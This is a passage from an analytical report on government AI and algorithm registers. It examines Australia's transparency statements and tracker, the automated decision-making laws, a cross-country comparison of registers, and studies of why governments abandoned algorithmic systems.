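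Outside criticism improved publication. In James Paterson's *Labor's secrecy culture extends to AI* (2025), the opposition attacked the government over missing statements. Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list of statements in February 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which runs the policy, published a list seven weeks later. The DTA said all 94 agencies bound by the policy had complied. Pan and colleagues had found no statement for 72 bodies in November 2025, but they counted many more bodies as bound. On either count, the criticism made the set of statements more complete but did not make the statements more informative.

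### What the policy update added

A new version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* follows the companies regulator's statement over time and shows the resulting changes. The regulator now keeps a register of its AI uses, names an official responsible for each one, carries out impact assessments and reports high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency. But the register is internal, and the regulator warns that it may not disclose AI used for surveillance or enforcement, where people might most want to know about it.

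These duties could help officials find bad systems, as similar paperwork seems to have done in Dutch agencies. But a critical audience learns very little from them unless agencies publish the registers or the assessments.

### What a public tracker found

Ben Swift of the Australian National University runs the tracker, which has saved a copy of every statement daily since 11 November 2025. Without these copies, agencies can overwrite a promise without leaving a trace, a problem that also affects the US inventories. The project's stated aim is to keep "every draft" (Swift 2025, *APS AI Tracker*).

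ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* reports that the tracker had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements and 175 groups of passages shared between agencies. The tracker scores each statement by the proportion of its text that appears in neither another agency's statement nor the Digital Transformation Agency's template. The health department, which runs a disputed aged-care tool, scored 0%.

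Shared wording does not make a statement false, and two agencies that use the same office software may reasonably describe it in the same way. The tracker also cannot prove who copied whom. ANU Cybernetics' *Reading the data* explains that agencies did much of their borrowing before the tracker started. For 41 of the 175 groups, several agencies share the earliest date. But a reader is unlikely to learn much about what an agency does differently from a statement made up entirely of shared wording.

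Changes to the statements can be more revealing than the statements themselves. In February 2026 the social services department added a list of its AI tools and removed a promise to try to protect the public from negative impacts, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The department also promised that a person would check every output, so the edit may not have weakened protection in practice. In October the information regulator dropped its claim not to use AI and published a new statement with the date left as "XXXXX", according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. A language model writes the tracker's summaries, but readers can check them against the saved text.

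### The promised law on automated decisions

The royal commission's recommendations had been closer to what critics need. It recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit the systems, which the government committed only to "considering", according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

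A consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025. By May 2026 the Attorney-General's Department (2026) was still developing the framework. In a submission to the information regulator that month, it warned that guidance recommending the publication of algorithms could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud. Those concerns are real for a fraud score, but they would have been a poor reason to hide Robodebt's method, because knowing that it averaged income would not have helped anyone game it.

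Australia's information regulator (OAIC) had already found that existing disclosure duties were not working. Freedom-of-information law requires agencies to publish the rules they use to make decisions about the public. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that Parliament had authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. Some of the others may not use their power to automate, but the regulator did not ask them.

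Meanwhile, another system had caused an outcry after the health department made it compulsory in November 2025 for deciding how much support older people receive at home. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when they believed it was wrong. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that people requested 834 internal reviews, the Ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Senate passed a bill to restore assessors' judgement. By September 2026 the government had allowed corrections only for results that were "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

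That took less than a year, far less time than Robodebt, though the remedy was narrower. Older people attract more political sympathy than people accused of owing welfare debts, and trained assessors could say from experience that a result looked wrong. The Senate's vote also put pressure on the government, which the committee's 2017 recommendation had not done. No disclosure scheme seems to have played a part.

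According to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026), the government announced in July 2026 that the attorney-general would lead work on the framework. Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would create a public register, require human override for high-risk systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX lists no votes on the bill.

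From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use to make decisions that significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty covers ordinary software as well as AI, even where a person makes the final decision. It would therefore have covered Robodebt, but a recipient who read the policy would not have learned that the department divided a year's income by 26, only that it used tax records to calculate debts.

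## What the cases share and where they differ

Neither Robodebt nor England's exam formula came to light through an official list. The table compares nine schemes that require or invite agencies to publish. The last column lists any known change to a system after publication, whether or not publication caused it.

| Scheme | Who discloses | Who decides what to list | Asks about risks or appeals? | Old versions | Penalty for not publishing | Known change to a system |
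|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 35 | City agencies | Each agency | Neither | Yearly reports | None known | None known |
| California's inventory | State agencies | Each agency | Some entries cover both | Yearly inventories | None known | None known |
| Canada's impact assessments | About 97 federal institutions | Each department | Both | Unclear | None specified | None known |
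| Canada's AI Register | Federal institutions | Central office, using existing data | Neither | First version only so far | None known | None known |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Any public body that joins | Each body | Risks | Unclear | None, because joining is voluntary | None known |
| UK transparency records | Central departments and agencies that deal with the public | Each department | Both | Unclear | None in law, but funding depends on a promise to publish | None known |
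| US federal inventories | Most federal agencies | Each agency | Both, for deployed high-impact uses | Yearly files with no log of changes | None known | Some uses paused or retired in 2026 |
| EU AI Act database | Providers and public bodies | Providers and public bodies | Summaries of impact assessments | No entries yet | Fines, if the member state applies them to public bodies | None, because it is not open |
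| Australia's transparency statements | 94 federal agencies | Each agency | General safeguards only | Agencies overwrite them, but a university project keeps copies | None | None known |

Only the US row shows agencies pausing or dropping systems, and the April 2026 deadline for safeguards may explain that better than publication does. The other rows are weak evidence that publication had no effect, because an agency that corrects a model has little reason to announce it.

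### Disclosure often stops before the first step

California's first inventory and many of New York City's returns failed at the first of the five steps because agencies reported that they had nothing to list. The EU's database has not reached that step. Most governments have no such scheme. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three reported a compulsory repository of uses and ten an optional one.

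Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries from 14 national registers and two international collections, including the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch. They sorted the registers' questions into 23 comparable fields, such as a system's purpose, supplier and legal basis. They left out registers in Australia, China and India because they could not obtain the underlying data. The same system can appear in more than one source, so the total may count some systems more than once.

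When two sources covered the same country, they seldom listed the same systems. For the UK, the government's repository had 133 records and Tech Watch had 135, but Das and Guha could confirm only six matches. For the Netherlands, the national register had 1,507 entries and Tech Watch had 168, and they confirmed nine matches. The overlap was larger for Norway, where 48 of Tech Watch's 65 entries were also in the national list.

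These figures show that a reader who consults only the official register will miss uses of AI that others have already found. They don't prove that the national registers are missing hundreds of systems, because the sources define AI differently, about 41% of Tech Watch's records describe pilots, and two lists may use different names for the same tool.

### Few registers have a known audience

The second step requires a capable reader, and there is little evidence about who reads registers. For *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) interviewed three people who run repositories in Chile, the UK and the EU, and six who supply or use the information. Nine interviews are enough to learn what users want, but not how many users there are.

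The comparison shows a trade-off between the number of systems covered and the detail given about each. When it was made, the UK had only nine records, some with 72 items of information. Tech Watch had 1,666 cases with 46 items each. Chile's repository covered 101 tools, with no more than 19 items each.

Adolfo Ibáñez University compiles and funds the Chilean repository, so agencies do not control what it lists. This avoids the main weakness of self-reporting, but the university lacks inside access to agencies and can provide less detail. Arriagada and Garrido work at the university, so they are not neutral judges of the repository's value.

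The cases also differ in whether governments volunteered the information or someone demanded it, for example through a records request or a lawsuit. Critics have learned more about faults from information that was demanded. Campaigners got the British benefits department's analysis of bias by asking for it, and Bits of Freedom obtained Dutch cities' impact assessments the same way. Registers can make such requests easier to write, but the Dutch watchdogs Nieuwenhuizen interviewed did not find the entries useful.

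### Most registers omit what a critic needs

To find a fault, a reader needs to know more than a system's name and purpose. All 16 sources that Das and Guha compared give a system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 give a description and say what stage the system has reached. By their count, very few ask the questions that would help a critic:

- how people can appeal (only the US);
- what the risks are (the Netherlands and the US);
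- what law permits the system (France and the Netherlands);
- whether anyone outside the agency has evaluated it (France and the US).

The count seems to miss the UK, whose template includes questions about both appeals and risks. Das and Guha may have used the short summary data attached to each British record rather than the record itself. Even if the UK were counted, only two of the 16 would include questions about appeals.

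Registers also differ in how many of their questions agencies answer. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies completed on average only 55% of those that applied. Argentina's register was fully complete but has only five fields. A completion rate alone therefore favours registers with fewer fields. Incomplete answers can also be useful to critics, as with the unfinished impact assessment for the face-scanning app used by US immigration officers.

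Governments show no sign of settling on a common set of fields for their registers. Das and Guha measured the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields both used by the number at least one used. Pairs that opened within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and pairs that opened further apart averaged 0.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Canada's register and Australia's statements usually stop at this third step because they don't give error rates. Most Dutch entries have the same weakness. Peljto and colleagues report Nieuwenhuizen's finding that only 5% of Dutch entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

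### An audit of two German platforms

Peljto and colleagues tested two German platforms against a checklist from a proposal for a national register, which Germany does not have. Lorenz wrote the 2025 proposal, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published it. The closest substitute for a register is MaKI, short for Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), which opened in January 2025. Federal bodies can list their AI there voluntarily, and by May 2026 it described 115 active systems. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS), presents 1,305 AI projects, mostly from science and industry.

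For each item on the checklist, the researchers looked at what any visitor could see and answered "yes", "no", "partially" or, when an outsider could not tell, "no access". They then grouped the items by the goals in Lorenz's proposal. The table shows the number of items with each answer for four of those goals. Some items count towards more than one goal.

| Goal | Platform | Yes | No | Partially | No access |
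|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed information on each system | MaKI | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| | PLS | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks on the quality of entries | MaKI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | PLS | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Reports and feedback for the public | MaKI | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| | PLS | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Traceability and duties to report | MaKI | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| | PLS | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

MaKI's 25 positive answers in the first row are less impressive than they look. It gets a "yes" for having a field for data protection impact assessments, although that field was empty for every system the researchers examined. Every item also has the same weight, so an agency's logo counts as much as the results of a fundamental rights assessment. Peljto and colleagues warn readers about this weighting.

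The audit is more persuasive about what outsiders cannot check. They could not tell whether anyone at MaKI reviews the entries, how often agencies must update them or whether the platform keeps old versions. Neither platform let people comment on a particular system. The researchers also found no entries from the federal police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

It is a little unfair to judge PLS as a government register, because its purpose is to promote research and innovation. It is fairer to judge MaKI that way, since it describes itself as the federal administration's transparency register. But Peljto and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps officials find and reuse each other's software.

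### Pressure usually comes from outside the scheme

None of the nine schemes gives readers a direct way to make an agency fix a fault they find. British MPs got the benefits department to publish more about its fraud model but not to change it, and US immigration officers kept using their face-scanning app despite criticism from members of Congress.

Disclosure may not follow promptly even after a court victory. According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the foundation still did not have BOSCO's source code at the end of the year, more than three months after Spain's Supreme Court ruled in its favour.

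Researchers have studied systems that governments cancelled to find out what makes agencies stop using them.

### Sixty-one systems that governments paused or cancelled

The Data Justice Lab, a research group that studies how governments and companies use data, looked for such systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They found 61 systems, of which 33 were in North America. They studied 12 cases in depth, including Robodebt and SyRI, and interviewed 23 people.

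Governments stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. They banned or suspended the other 18 in advance. Many of those 18 cases were bans on face recognition, and Redden and colleagues caution that some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban.

The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision.

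| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| A company withdrew the system | 3 |

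The numbers add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so we cannot tell from them which factor mattered most in any one case. "Legal action" also includes city council votes for bans, which account for nine of the 19 cases. Of the ten legal challenges, eight succeeded, one was still pending and one led the government to stop the system before a court reviewed it.

Almost every case with a critical official review also had critical press coverage. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted such coverage, and 18 ended because of an official review or a legal challenge. This pattern fits the history of the Toxics Release Inventory, where publicity worked mostly through officials who had power of their own.

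### Why cancelled systems cannot settle the question

Redden and colleagues studied only cancelled systems, so they cannot say whether criticism makes cancellation more likely. Journalists had investigated 24 of the 61 systems, or 39%. That share would suggest that coverage mattered a great deal if journalists had investigated only 5% of the systems that governments kept, but not if they had investigated 39% of those too. The search method also inflates the figure, because keyword searches miss systems that agencies drop without any public mention.

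The study also does not test official disclosure. Redden and colleagues write that in many cases the public learned of a system from the press, and that the lack of government registers made patterns hard to identify. They finished their main research in September 2020, the month Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers. The study is therefore evidence about outside pressure in general. It cannot show that a register would have produced that pressure sooner, although the researchers recommend registers for that reason.

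### Newer studies of abandoned systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies. The owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using 16. The campaigns tended to go through six phases: people discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, spread the word, argue with the owner and get a decision, and then the owner winds the system down. These phases are close to the five steps, except that they begin with a discovery, which need not come from the agency.

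In Pittsburgh, the police had tried out crime-prediction software for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students then used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. Oregon's human services department decided to end a four-year pilot of a child welfare score two weeks after the Associated Press published a story on it. During those two weeks, a US senator had contacted officials about racial bias.

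Most owners who gave up an algorithm chose to do so. When courts or regulators had to force the others, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut.

Including 16 algorithms that survived improves the study's design but does not make it a fair test. Johnson and colleagues picked the 40 cases for their variety and because there was plenty of public information about them, so the 24 that did not survive can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed. All 40 had also attracted a campaign, so the study cannot show what happens to the many systems that nobody opposes.

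Johnson and colleagues also looked at what happened to people after a system ended, which the five steps leave out. In most cases, the system's owner did not revisit the decisions the algorithm had influenced. England's regraded exams and Idaho's restored care budgets were exceptions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose benefits an algorithm had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

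*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) shows how much the reasons found for abandoning AI systems depend on the source of the cases. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The table shows how many cases in each group involved each reason for stopping.

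| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people involved or affected | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical and data problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or skills | 4 | 9 |

The survey was tiny, covered companies as well as public bodies and relied on volunteers from professional networks. But the contrast is large and easy to explain. A public database records scandals, whereas people inside an organisation see projects fail because the data are poor or the money runs out. Studies of public cases therefore probably exaggerate how often outside pressure ends a system.

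The five projects that went ahead support the opposite conclusion. In each, an insider had doubts that outsiders may never have heard. Publishing test results, rather than only a description of a system's purpose, would give critics a chance to raise such doubts.

None of these studies compares listed systems with similar unlisted ones. The British rules might make such a comparison possible, because central departments must publish records while councils can choose whether to. A researcher could follow similar tools in both groups and see which ones their owners changed. The comparison would need care because departments and councils differ in other ways, but it would test the effect of disclosure more directly than another collection of cancelled systems.

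### Three ways to read the evidence

Registers may make public bodies more disciplined internally. Nieuwenhuizen found signs of this among Dutch officials, and Peljto and colleagues mention similar findings from six other case studies of Dutch public bodies. The US deadline had a similar effect, with agencies completing risk answers or withdrawing systems. However, several large Dutch cities still struggled to identify their important algorithms.

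If the main benefit of a register is discipline among officials, it may not need to be public. Australia's companies regulator keeps an internal one. Officials plausibly take more care over a form that strangers might read, but nobody seems to have compared public registers with internal ones, and most of the evidence comes from the officials who fill them in.

Another interpretation is that registers give watchdogs information they can use. The evidence for this is modest but more concrete, because outsiders have used official lists in ways that anyone can check. In New York, Zou compared the state's inventory with contracts and found systems missing from the inventory. Das and colleagues needed older US inventories to trace agencies that had dropped the high-impact label. Much of the value in both cases came from comparing the list with other records, which suggests that stable identifiers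 and old versions matter as much as long descriptions.

Critics offer a third reading, that registers take the place of enforceable limits. In their study of Canada's register, Das and colleagues ask whether such lists enable accountability or "merely institutionalize its appearance". This reading fits New York City, where the council reduced the first bill to a task force, and Britain, where ministers habitually cite the transparency records when MPs ask for a full list.

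But governments can combine disclosure with limits on use. The US government paired its inventory with a duty to stop unsafe uses. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments create registers and also decide with the public where they should not use automated systems. They also identified 13 American cities that had banned face recognition. A city can pass such a ban without a register, but it still needs some way to check whether its police obey it.
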